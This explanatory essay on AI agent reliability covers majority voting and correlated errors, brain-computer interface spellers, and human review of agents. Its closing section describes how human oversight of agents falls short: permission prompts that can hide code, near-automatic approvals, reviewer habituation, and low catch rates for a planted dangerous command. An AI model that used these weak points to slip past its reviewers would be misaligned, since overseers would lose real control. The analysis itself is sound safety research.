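With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces per colour, none with 15 and nearly all with 16, so length can't explain these results. Pushkin and Abbé found that both models were almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. When they failed, the models usually chose a good move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one piece from a long block of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

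Voting pushes the accuracy of a step towards 100% if the right answer is the most common one, and towards zero if a wrong answer is more common. Suppose a single step caused all of o4-mini's failures with 12 pieces. A success rate of 16% would mean that about 37% of its answers on that step were right. Raising the required lead from 3 votes to 10 would then reduce success to 0.4%.

LEAD gives the model a little more context on difficult steps. The harness first collects n separate answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before, and takes a vote among these predictions for the current step. On its hardest step with 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

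The method used about 4.7 times as many tokens as plain voting for o4-mini with 13 pieces. It also relies on disagreement among the initial answers to identify a hard step. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer so consistently that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial answers to 70 before the harness detected any disagreement.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen say these failures can defeat redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading work on them since the 1970s. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They define a common-cause failure as requiring both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism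 that exposes all the components to it. For an agent's votes, the cause might be a misleading tool result, and the coupling mechanism is the prompt from which every vote is generated.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the *beta-factor model*. It assigns a share β of each component's failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail. If each vote has an error rate e, a majority of three is wrong with a probability of about

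βe + 3((1 − β)e)²

More votes shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With e = 0.01 and β = 1%, a majority of three has an error rate of about 0.0004, and no number of votes can reduce it below 0.0001. By the step-length formula, the 50% length therefore cannot exceed about 6,900 steps. For this model with a lead of four votes, MAKER's formula predicts 99% success over a million steps. If 1% of the errors were shared, the run would contain about 100 wrong decisions, and its chance of success would be effectively zero.

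| Share of errors common to all votes | Lowest possible error rate | Longest possible 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 69,000 steps |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 6,900 steps |
| 10% | 0.001 | 690 steps |
| 100% | 0.01 | 69 steps |

Voting can therefore increase the length of task that an agent completes half the time by a factor of at most 1/β. In MAKER's case, β must have been very small. MAKER made a million decisions without a mistake, so its rate of wrong decisions was below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If one vote in a thousand was wrong, the votes shared fewer than 0.3% of their errors. On Checkers Jumping, by contrast, a few hard steps were enough to make voting useless.

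### Independently written programs

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared errors by using different programs instead of copies of one. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The method was expensive because the customer had to pay for every version. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made code cheap.

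The best-known test of the method is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million new cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

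The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made their results wrong in borderline cases. Different backgrounds offered little protection, since the shared failures involved programs from both universities and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several of the common faults.

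In their published counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 cases. Across all possible groups of three programs, at least two failed together on an average of 37 cases, so a vote would have reduced failures about nineteenfold. If the errors had been independent, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold, to about one case in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be much less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is worthless, and they warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misrepresenting it.

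The data also show that the beta-factor model can underestimate how often a vote fails. When one program failed, another program picked at random failed on the same case 1.8% of the time. If β were 1.8% and every common failure affected all the programs, as the model assumes, a majority of three would fail on about 14 cases. The real number is 37 because many faults affected only some of the programs, and two wrong votes out of three are enough to lose. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that, for three or more models, how often each pair errs together does not determine how often all of them do, so a designer who wants to predict the result of a vote has to measure the whole group.

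### Errors shared by different language models

Using several language models is the closest equivalent to hiring several programming teams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

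Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

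These agreement rates exaggerate how much the models themselves have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models, or people, would agree more often than random guessers. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the high agreement among accurate models, because two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error when the key is wrong. For a vote, however, a tempting wrong option is a shared cause of failure, whatever makes it tempting.

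*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affected an actual vote. When several of the 15 models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison favors the single model, because a developer may not know in advance which model is best and the weaker models had equal votes. Still, if the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right more than 90.5% of the time even if each model were right only two-thirds of the time.

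At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves that no method of choosing among the models' answers can exceed this share, since every model was wrong on the other 1.6%. A better method of choosing, such as checking each answer against the text of the law, could raise accuracy from 84.3% toward that limit.

Models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer with high confidence, so confidence is not a reliable way to detect shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), one OpenAI model and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and the OpenAI and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show that they shared more errors than chance would produce.

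Mixing models may work better for execution errors than for gaps in knowledge. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different steps of Checkers Jumping, so one model's votes might correct another's, though they did not test this. Mixing would probably help less on a legal question with a tempting wrong answer, because the models may have learned the same misconception from similar texts.

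A developer can measure the limit for a particular agent by collecting many votes on each of a sample of steps with known answers and counting how often the most common answer is wrong. That share is roughly the error rate that more votes cannot remove. Showing that it is below 0.0001 would require about 30,000 steps in which the most common answer is always right, or 600,000 calls at 20 votes per step. The puzzle researchers could generate the correct answers automatically, but for most office work a person would have to supply them.

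## Accuracy, correction and speed in brain-computer interfaces

*Brain-computer interfaces* (BCIs) let people write messages or control devices when they cannot move or speak. As in an agent's task, both the selections and the corrections can go wrong. But the user knows the right answer at every step, so researchers can easily measure accuracy and work out how long it takes to write a text and correct its errors.

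### The P300 speller

*Talking off the Top of Your Head* (Farwell and Donchin, 1988) introduced the classic design. The user wears electrodes on the scalp, watches a grid of 36 characters and attends to one. The six rows and six columns flash one at a time in random order. About 300 milliseconds after a flash that includes the attended character, the voltage at the electrodes briefly rises, a response called the *P300*. The computer finds the row and the column that evoked the strongest responses and selects the character where they cross.

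A single response is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so the speller repeats the flashes. In *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller*, Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010) used 125-millisecond flashes separated by gaps of the same length, so a round of 12 flashes took three seconds. Their speller made a selection after five rounds, or 15 seconds, and displayed it a second later. They used fewer rounds than usual so that the speller would make errors.

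More rounds make a selection more reliable but slower. If the noise is independent between rounds, halving it takes four times as many rounds, so going from 5 rounds to 20 would lengthen the flashing from 15 seconds to a minute. Extra rounds work much like extra votes on an agent's step, except that the speller adds up the strength of the responses instead of counting answers.

Speed and accuracy have to be judged together. Farwell and Donchin estimated that their users could communicate 2.3 characters a minute. *The Mental Prosthesis* (Donchin, Spencer and Wijesinghe, 2000) reported 7.8 a minute at 80% accuracy for an offline version. The size of the improvement depends on how long a user would take to correct the other 20%.

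### Information transfer rate

Researchers usually combine accuracy and speed into the *information transfer rate* (ITR). *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (Arslan and Sinha, 2023) calls this measure "popular and widely used". Its formula goes back to *Brain–Computer Interface Technology* (Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2000).

Suppose an interface offers N options and the user is equally likely to want any of them. Before the selection, identifying the intended option takes log₂ N bits of information. After it, the intended option is the selected one with probability p, and each of the other N − 1 options with probability (1 − p)/(N − 1). The uncertainty that remains is

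−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(N − 1))

Subtracting this from log₂ N gives the information that one selection conveys:

B = log₂ N + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(N − 1))

The ITR is B divided by the time per selection. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *Brain-Computer Interface ITR Calculator* points out that log₂ N is the only positive term in B, and the other two are deductions for errors. For 36 characters and 90% accuracy, B is 5.170 − 0.137 − 0.845, or about 4.19 bits per selection. At 16 seconds per selection, the ITR is 15.7 bits per minute.

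Thompson, Quitadamo and colleagues (2014), in *Performance measurement for brain–computer or brain–machine interfaces*, list four assumptions behind the formula:

1. The interface is stable and has no memory, so earlier selections don't affect later ones.
2. The user is equally likely to want each option.
3. Accuracy is the same for every option.
4. A wrong selection is equally likely to be any of the other options.

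Real spellers typically violate several of these assumptions. English text contains many more Es than Qs, and a letter that a reader could have guessed conveys less than log₂ N bits, so the formula overstates the information in ordinary writing. Clustered errors have the opposite effect, because the formula ignores the clue that a wrong selection gives to the right one. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, cite measurements in which 85% of wrong selections were next to the intended character or in its row or column.

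### Backspacing as a random walk

The ITR formula also has no term for correcting errors. Suppose the user wants a text without mistakes, deletes every wrong character with a backspace, and selects the backspace with the same accuracy p as any other character. A correct selection brings the user one step closer to the finished text. A wrong selection moves the user one step further away, because it adds a character to delete or, if it is an accidental backspace, removes a correct one. The distance to the finished text is therefore a *random walk*, a quantity that goes up or down by one at random.

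Let T be the average number of selections needed to get one step closer. The user makes one selection. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and the user then has to make up two steps, one to undo the error and one to type the intended character:

T = 1 + (1 − p) × 2T

so

T = 1/(2p − 1)

At 90% accuracy, a correct character takes 1.25 selections on average. The table compares this number with the ITR for a grid of 36 characters:

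| Accuracy | Bits per selection (ITR formula) | Selections per correct character |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.63 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 4.19 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 3.42 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.15 | 5 |
| 55% | 1.87 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.61 | no finite average |
| 45% | 1.36 | no finite average |

At or below 50% accuracy, errors arrive at least as fast as the user can remove them. At exactly 50%, a user who kept going would eventually finish, but the average time is infinite. At an accuracy p below 50%, the user may never finish, because the chance of ever getting one character further is only p/(1 − p). At 45% accuracy that chance is 82%, so the chance of ever completing a 20-character text is 0.82^20, or about 2%. Just above 50%, the time varies widely. At 55% accuracy, 100 characters take 1,000 selections on average, with a standard deviation of about 315.

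At 45% accuracy, each selection still carries 1.36 bits of usable information. If errors are spread evenly over the grid, the right character comes up in 45% of selections and each wrong one in only 1.6%. A user could therefore write accurately by selecting every character several times and letting the computer keep the most common one. Voting can improve a model that is right less than half the time in the same way. The ITR describes what an ideal code could achieve, and correcting errors by backspacing falls well short of that when accuracy is low.

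Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi proposed a measure that takes the method of correction into account in *The Utility Metric* (2010). Utility is the average benefit of a selection divided by the average time it takes. For a speller with a backspace it is

U = b(2p − 1)/c

where c is the time per selection and b the value of a correct character. Utility is zero at or below 50% accuracy. With b = 1, it is the number of correct characters per unit of time. A researcher who wants bits can set b to log₂(N − 1), because one of the N options is the backspace. At 90% accuracy, the grid then yields 4.10 bits per selection, close to the 4.19 of the ITR formula. At 70%, it yields 2.05 instead of 2.75.

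### When the two measures disagree

The ITR can favour the setting that produces text more slowly. Suppose a speller with 36 characters can make a selection in four seconds with 70% accuracy or in eight seconds with 95% accuracy:

| | 70% in 4 seconds | 95% in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ITR | 0.69 bits per second | 0.58 bits per second |
| Selections per correct character | 2.5 | 1.11 |
| Time per correct character | 10 seconds | 8.9 seconds |

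The faster setting has a 19% higher ITR, but a 100-character message takes nearly two minutes longer with it.

The comparison also depends on how selection time is defined. Many spellers pause between characters so the user can find the next one, and researchers disagree about whether to include the pause. If the four- and eight-second selection times exclude a 3.5-second pause, including it changes the ITRs to 0.37 and 0.40 bits per second, and the more accurate setting scores higher on both measures. Thompson and colleagues recommend including the pause because leaving it out would hide the advantage of an interface that doesn't need one.

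When a session includes backspaces, the information transfer rate (ITR) can be higher for someone who makes more errors. Speier and colleagues imagine people who each take ten minutes to type the same ten characters and correct all their errors. With a 36-character grid, someone who makes no errors needs 10 selections and scores 5.2 bits a minute. Someone who makes five errors needs 20 selections, 15 of them right, and scores 6.2 because the formula counts the corrections as additional messages.

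*Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) compared the measures on real typing. The 22 participants, nine of whom had the motor neuron disease ALS, copied 23-character sentences and corrected their errors. For the 75 slowest completed sentences, the ITR overestimated the actual output, especially at low accuracy. Utility matched the actual output in all but two cases, where the user had typed several more letters before noticing an error and had to delete those as well.

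If a user deletes every error immediately, the final text has as many characters as there were correct selections minus wrong ones, so the utility formula has to give the observed speed. The match between predicted and observed speed is therefore weak support for the formula, though it does confirm that the users nearly always noticed errors immediately. The comparison also leaves out sentences that took longer than 15 minutes, where low accuracy would do the most harm.

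The choice of measure matters because designers use it to tune their systems. Speier and colleagues reanalysed a speller that stops flashing once one character is probable enough. Maximizing the ITR put the threshold at 86%, and maximizing accuracy put it at 98%. Their own measure, which accounts for the predictability of English and for typical errors, put it at 49%. By that measure, the speller conveyed 16.1 bits a minute at the 86% threshold, 13.1 at 98% and 17.1 at 49%. The 49% threshold had to score highest because it was chosen to maximize that measure. It suits spelling when the reader can guess the intended word from a misspelling, but it would be a bad setting for controlling a wheelchair.

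Thompson and colleagues recommend reporting raw decoding performance (how well the system turns brain signals into selections) separately from the performance of the final output, after any error correction or word prediction. They consider the information transfer rate (ITR) acceptable for raw decoding and prefer utility for final output. Of the 72 papers they surveyed, 38 reported only accuracy, which doesn't take time into account.

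### Error signals from the brain

When a user sees the wrong letter appear, their brain produces a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. It starts with a dip in voltage about a quarter of a second after the letter appears, followed by a larger rise. If the computer detects this signal, it can cancel the letter without the user having to select backspace.

*Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) tested the idea with eleven people. The speller shows options one after another in the centre of the screen, for users who can't move their eyes. The user first selects one of six groups of characters and then a character from that group. After each selection, the computer checks for an error signal and, if it finds one, shows a red cross and repeats the flashes. A twelfth person, whose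 accuracy was below 50%, could not spell at all, as the random walk would predict.

The detector correctly classified 89.1% of selections as right or wrong, and spelling speed rose by 49.0% on average. The 49.0% is the mean of each person's percentage change, and the slowest spellers contributed most to it. One of them went from 0.9 to 2.4 characters a minute. The group's mean speed rose by about a third, from 1.7 to 2.2 characters a minute, and two people became slower.

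A simple extension of the utility formula explains why the benefit depends on accuracy. Let h be the share of wrong selections that the detector catches and f the share of right selections that it cancels by mistake. A selection brings the user a step closer if it is right and survives, and sets the user back if it is wrong and goes unnoticed. The average progress per selection is

p(1 − f) − (1 − p)(1 − h)

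Without a detector it is 2p − 1, so detection helps only if

(1 − p)h > pf

As with a language model that revises its own answers, the detector has to catch more errors than it cancels right selections.

Schmidt and colleagues set the detector to cancel about 5% of correct selections. The detector's accuracy was 89.1% and roughly 21% of selections were wrong, which implies that it caught about two-thirds of the errors. The condition then predicts that detection stops helping when selection accuracy reaches about 93%. In the experiment, the break-even point was 95%.

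Most detectors have been worse. *Moving Away From Error-Related Potentials to Achieve Spelling Correction in P300 Spellers* (Mainsah, Morton and colleagues, 2015) reports that detectors in earlier online studies caught 40% to 60% of errors and accepted 80% to 90% of correct selections. A detector in the middle of those ranges would speed up a speller with 70% accuracy by 11% and slow one with 90% accuracy by about the same amount. This may help explain why results have been mixed. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review, describes an early study with little or no improvement for its two participants, and a later one in which six people with motor disabilities gained 0.37 bits per selection, about half the gain of able-bodied people of similar age.

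The 49.0% also depends on the baseline. Schmidt and colleagues limited the number of flashes so that accuracy was only slightly above 70%, which left many errors for the detector to catch. Judging from the speed of their most accurate participant, a selection with two rounds of flashes took about nine seconds, most of it for countdowns and feedback. A third round would have added 1.2 seconds, or about 14%. By the backspace formula, raising accuracy from 70% to 73% would have offset that added time. A fairer test would run the speller without a detector at its own best number of rounds.

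The source of a detector's training examples also mattered. Schmidt and colleagues trained one detector on artificial errors in a quick button-pressing game and another on errors that people had seen while spelling. Only the second produced a significant gain over spelling without detection. Practice could have contributed to this gain, because the second detector was always used later in the session, but users' accuracy in selecting characters did not differ significantly between the conditions.

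### Dictionary correction

Software can also correct a word after the user has typed it. *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, another 2014 review, describes spellers in which the user keeps typing after an error and relies on the software to correct it.

Mainsah and colleagues compared this approach with error signals in a simulation based on brain recordings from 19 people. The grid had 72 options, and the simulated speller used a single round of flashes, which made raw decoding very poor. The table shows averages for each method, out of 266 characters and 50 words:

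| Method | Characters right | Words right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28% | 3% |
| Replace flagged characters with the second choice | 18% | 1% |
| Dictionary, most frequent matching word | 44% | 25% |
| Dictionary with error signals | 43% | 24% |
| Dictionary with letter probabilities | 53% | 34% |
| Dictionary with perfect error detection | 53% | 33% |

Replacing flagged characters lowered accuracy for 18 of the 19 people, by up to 47%. The dictionary raised accuracy for everyone, by 35% to 185%, and adding letter probabilities increased the gain to between 44% and 416%.

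Replacement failed because it added so little information. The detector was unreliable, and the computer replaced each flagged character with its second choice, which came from the same noisy recording as the first. On average, the method reduced the number of right characters from 73 to 48, even after counting any errors it fixed, so it must have replaced at least a third of the characters that were already right. Schmidt and colleagues' speller instead responded to a flagged selection with new flashes and a new recording. It also started from an accuracy of nearly 80%, so the two results don't contradict each other.

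A dictionary adds information from outside the recording, because very few strings of letters are words. In one example, the speller produced "-R-VING", where the hyphens stand for selections that were not letters. The dictionary contains several matches, including CRAVING, DRIVING and PROVING. The decoder had given D the highest probability of any letter in the first position, which points to DRIVING. Letter probabilities worked as well as perfect error detection because they show both which selections were uncertain and which other letters the user might have meant.

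The simulation made correction easier than it would be in daily use. The computer was given the length of each word, and dictionary correction doesn't work for numbers or commands. The error signals came from people watching fake feedback that was wrong 20% of the time, while the simulated speller was wrong 72% of the time. Even the best method left nearly half the characters wrong, so a practical speller would need more flashes as well as a dictionary.

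### A reliable undo and the 80% minimum

A common rule of thumb holds that a speller needs 70% accuracy. Perdikis, Leeb and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical evaluation of BrainTree, a motor imagery hybrid BCI speller*, raised this threshold to 80% for interfaces in which each character takes several commands. BrainTree has only two commands, left and right, which the user gives by imagining movements, for example of a hand or the feet. Each character has its own sequence of lefts and rights, and a language model gives likely characters shorter sequences, which reduced the average length from 4.9 commands to 3.8. Most users undid a wrong command by briefly tensing a muscle they could still control.

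If A is the accuracy of a command, K the number of commands in a character's sequence, and undoing always works, a character takes an average of

K/A

commands. This is the formula for an agent that saves a checkpoint after every step. Without the undo, all K commands have to be right, which happens with probability A^K. At 90% accuracy and 3.8 commands, only 67% of characters would be right, and at 80% only 43%.

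A user can still finish a text at 43%, because the limit of 50% applies only to the backspace if the backspace has its own accuracy. Let a be the accuracy for ordinary characters and d the accuracy for the backspace. Deleting one wrong character takes 1/(2d − 1) selections on average, so a correct character takes

(1 + (1 − a)/(2d − 1))/a

This is finite whenever d is above 50%, however small a is. BrainTree's backspace takes two commands, so its accuracy is A², which exceeds 50% if A is above the theoretical minimum of 71%. The 80% is a practical minimum, since Perdikis and colleagues found that users could hardly keep going if a character took more than about 15 commands or a minute.

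Ten able-bodied people and six with severe disabilities tested BrainTree by copying four words. They completed all 64 tasks with the undo and the language model, and 62 of 64 without the language model. Eleven of them also tried it without the undo and completed 36 of 44 tasks. They did this last, when users had already become more accurate, so the undo may help more than the comparison suggests.

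Typing speed alone does not show the benefit. Users averaged 1.68 characters a minute with both features and 1.76 without the undo, because those who completed tasks without it were accurate enough to rarely need it. The 80% limit also comes from a small group who all had to reach 70% accuracy in training to take part. It depends, too, on how many commands a user will tolerate. With a reliable undo, the formula gives fewer than ten commands per character even at 50% accuracy.

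### Implants, language models and AI copilots

Electrodes implanted in the brain record a much clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp. In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021), Willett, Avansino and colleagues decoded a paralysed man's attempts to write by hand at 90 characters a minute. Raw accuracy was 94.1%, and an autocorrect program applied to the recordings afterwards raised it above 99%. According to the formula, the man would have produced about 79 correct characters a minute if he had corrected every error with an equally accurate backspace, whereas autocorrection requires no extra selections from the user.

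Speech implants depend even more on language models. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that decodes the sounds a person is trying to make, then uses a language model to find the most probable words. The system got about one sound in five wrong with both a 50-word and a 125,000-word vocabulary, but it got 9.1% of words wrong with the small vocabulary and 23.8% with the large one. Word errors were less frequent with the small vocabulary because it limited the possible sentences more.

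Later systems improved on this. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, reported that a man with ALS used an implant for more than eight months, and that it decoded 97.5% of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to sentences that people only imagined saying. With the 125,000-word vocabulary, it got at least a quarter of those words wrong.

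An *AI copilot* applies the same principle to movement. It estimates what the user is trying to do and shares control of the cursor or robot arm. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested copilots with an interface that reads signals from the scalp. With a copilot, a paralysed participant hit cursor targets at 3.9 times the rate without one, and could move blocks with a robot arm, which had been impossible before. These gains are in task performance and don't mean that the computer read the participant's brain signals 3.9 times as well.

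Language models and copilots help most when the user wants something likely. Suppose a decoder distinguishes two targets with 90% accuracy, and the copilot considers one of them 95% likely from the context. If the user wants the other one and the decoder reads the signal correctly, the combined probability of the intended target is

(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

so the copilot overrules a correct reading. If the copilot's estimate is well calibrated, this happens rarely and average accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. But a system that always chose the likelier target would also be right 95% of the time, and the user would have no control over it. An evaluator should therefore report success on unlikely goals separately. The same applies to text, where a language model can replace an unusual name with a common word. A misspelling at least shows that something went wrong, whereas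 a fluent sentence with the wrong word may mislead a reader who doesn't know what the user meant.

### From spellers to agents

The random walk applies to any agent that has to correct its mistakes with steps that can themselves go wrong. Suppose 95% of an agent's ordinary steps are right, and each failed repair adds another error. If 95% of its repairs work, it needs an average of 1.11 steps for each step of lasting progress. If only 55% work, it needs 1.58. If 50% or fewer work, the average is infinite. A dependable undo, such as restoring a file from version control, removes this 50% threshold, as the muscle signal did in BrainTree.

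The condition for error detectors also applies to AI agents if cancelling a right step requires one repeat and missing an error requires one extra repair. A checker that catches two-thirds of errors can then reject up to 7% of right steps and still be worth using when the agent's accuracy is 90%, but only 0.7% when it is 99%. If a missed error can ruin the whole task, the developer would have to adjust the condition to allow more false alarms. Schmidt and colleagues' results with two detectors also suggest that developers should train such a checker on the agent's own mistakes instead of artificial ones.

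Retrying often works better in a speller than in an agent. New flashes produce a recording with mostly new noise, so a second attempt can correct the first. The equivalent for an agent is new evidence, such as a test result, rather than the same prompt again. Agents also have only a partial counterpart to the speller's dictionary. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, much as a dictionary rejects a string that isn't a word, but it accepts a valid program that computes the wrong total.

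Spellers and agents differ most in who can recognise an error. The formula 1/(2p − 1) applies when someone notices every wrong selection at once. A speller's user can do this because they chose the letter beforehand and see the result within seconds. With an agent, often nobody knows beforehand what the right result of a step is. The shop owner who asks for a correct sales report can see that the last day of the month is missing, but usually can't tell whether the agent identified the right cause at step 6.

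## Human review and the cost of a finished task

A human reviewer can catch errors that the agent overlooks. But reviewers let some errors through, stop some steps that were right, and usually cost much more per minute than the agent. To predict what a reviewer adds, a developer needs the *miss rate* (the share of wrong steps that the reviewer accepts), the *false-alarm rate* (the share of right steps that the reviewer stops) and the time per check.

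### Adding a reviewer to a 50-step task

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, gets each one wrong with probability 0.01 and can't repair its own errors. It finishes 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its tasks. A reviewer who looks at every step and repairs 80% of the errors lowers the error rate to 0.002 per step, which raises success to 0.998⁵⁰, or 90%.

At half a minute per step, the reviewer spends 25 minutes on each run. The reviewer stops 0.4 wrong steps per run and, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 2.5 correct ones, so six out of seven stops are mistaken. If each stop takes three minutes to resolve, the reviewer spends a total of 34 minutes per run.

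Over 100 runs, that is 56 hours of work for 30 more finished tasks, or 112 minutes each. If failures are obvious at the end, a person who can do the task in less than 112 minutes would save time by letting the agent run alone and redoing the failed tasks by hand.

### Checking in nuclear plants

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how often people make mistakes in jobs such as operating a nuclear reactor. One of its most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. An analyst using THERP draws a job as a tree of tasks, gives each task a nominal error probability and combines the probabilities (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*). A later method, SPAR-H, uses a nominal error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action.

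When a second person checks the work, an error survives only if the checker misses it. If the first person errs with probability 0.01 and the checker independently misses 5% of errors, the probability of an uncaught error is 0.0005.

Independence is a generous assumption. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before looking at the code may accept the same misreading that led the agent astray. THERP therefore raises the second person's failure probability, k, according to how strongly it depends on the first failure. The last column applies the adjusted miss rate to the 50-step agent:

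| Dependence | Second person's failure probability | With k = 0.05 | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.05 | 98% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.19 | 91% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.53 | 77% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 61% |

Every formula in the table has the form a + (1 − a)k. With probability a, the second person is certain to fail too; otherwise, they fail at their usual rate, k. The value of a is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. As with common-cause failures in voting, the failure rate can't fall below a, however careful the second person is. Under high dependence, lowering the checker's k from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the share of errors missed only from 53% to 51%. Keeping k at 0.05 but reducing the dependence from high to low would cut it to 10%. Having reviewers examine the evidence before they read the agent's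 account of it may therefore help more than having them check more carefully.

Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for the three values and that it recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They estimated dependence from trials with student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. They also assumed a basic failure probability of 0.001, although the students failed one of the actions in a third of the trials. Using that action's own failure rate would lower one estimate from 53% to about 30%, though the observed rate may include some dependence. The pairs were also successive actions by one operator rather than an action and another person's check of it.

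### How closely people watch agents

Human review is still the usual safeguard. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and the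 data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Among Anthropic's business customers, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, where an unnoticed error can affect more later steps.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This high rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because if 1% of an agent's steps are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they do reject some kinds of request often.

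Permission prompts are also hard to judge. They show a command instead of its effect on the user's files, and approving a routine-looking command can authorize any code hidden in the script it runs (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). Human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Reviewing the finished code is no substitute for the prompts, because an action's effects may never appear in the code (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

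Some evidence suggests that reviewers scrutinize agents' work less as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

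Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. I don't find this decisive, because approvals usually need fewer comments than rejections, and better code also needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows which approvals were wrong. Three studies give very different catch rates, all of them well below the 80% in the worked example:

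| Study | What people checked | Errors caught | Right results rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among permission prompts | 14% | not reported | not reported |
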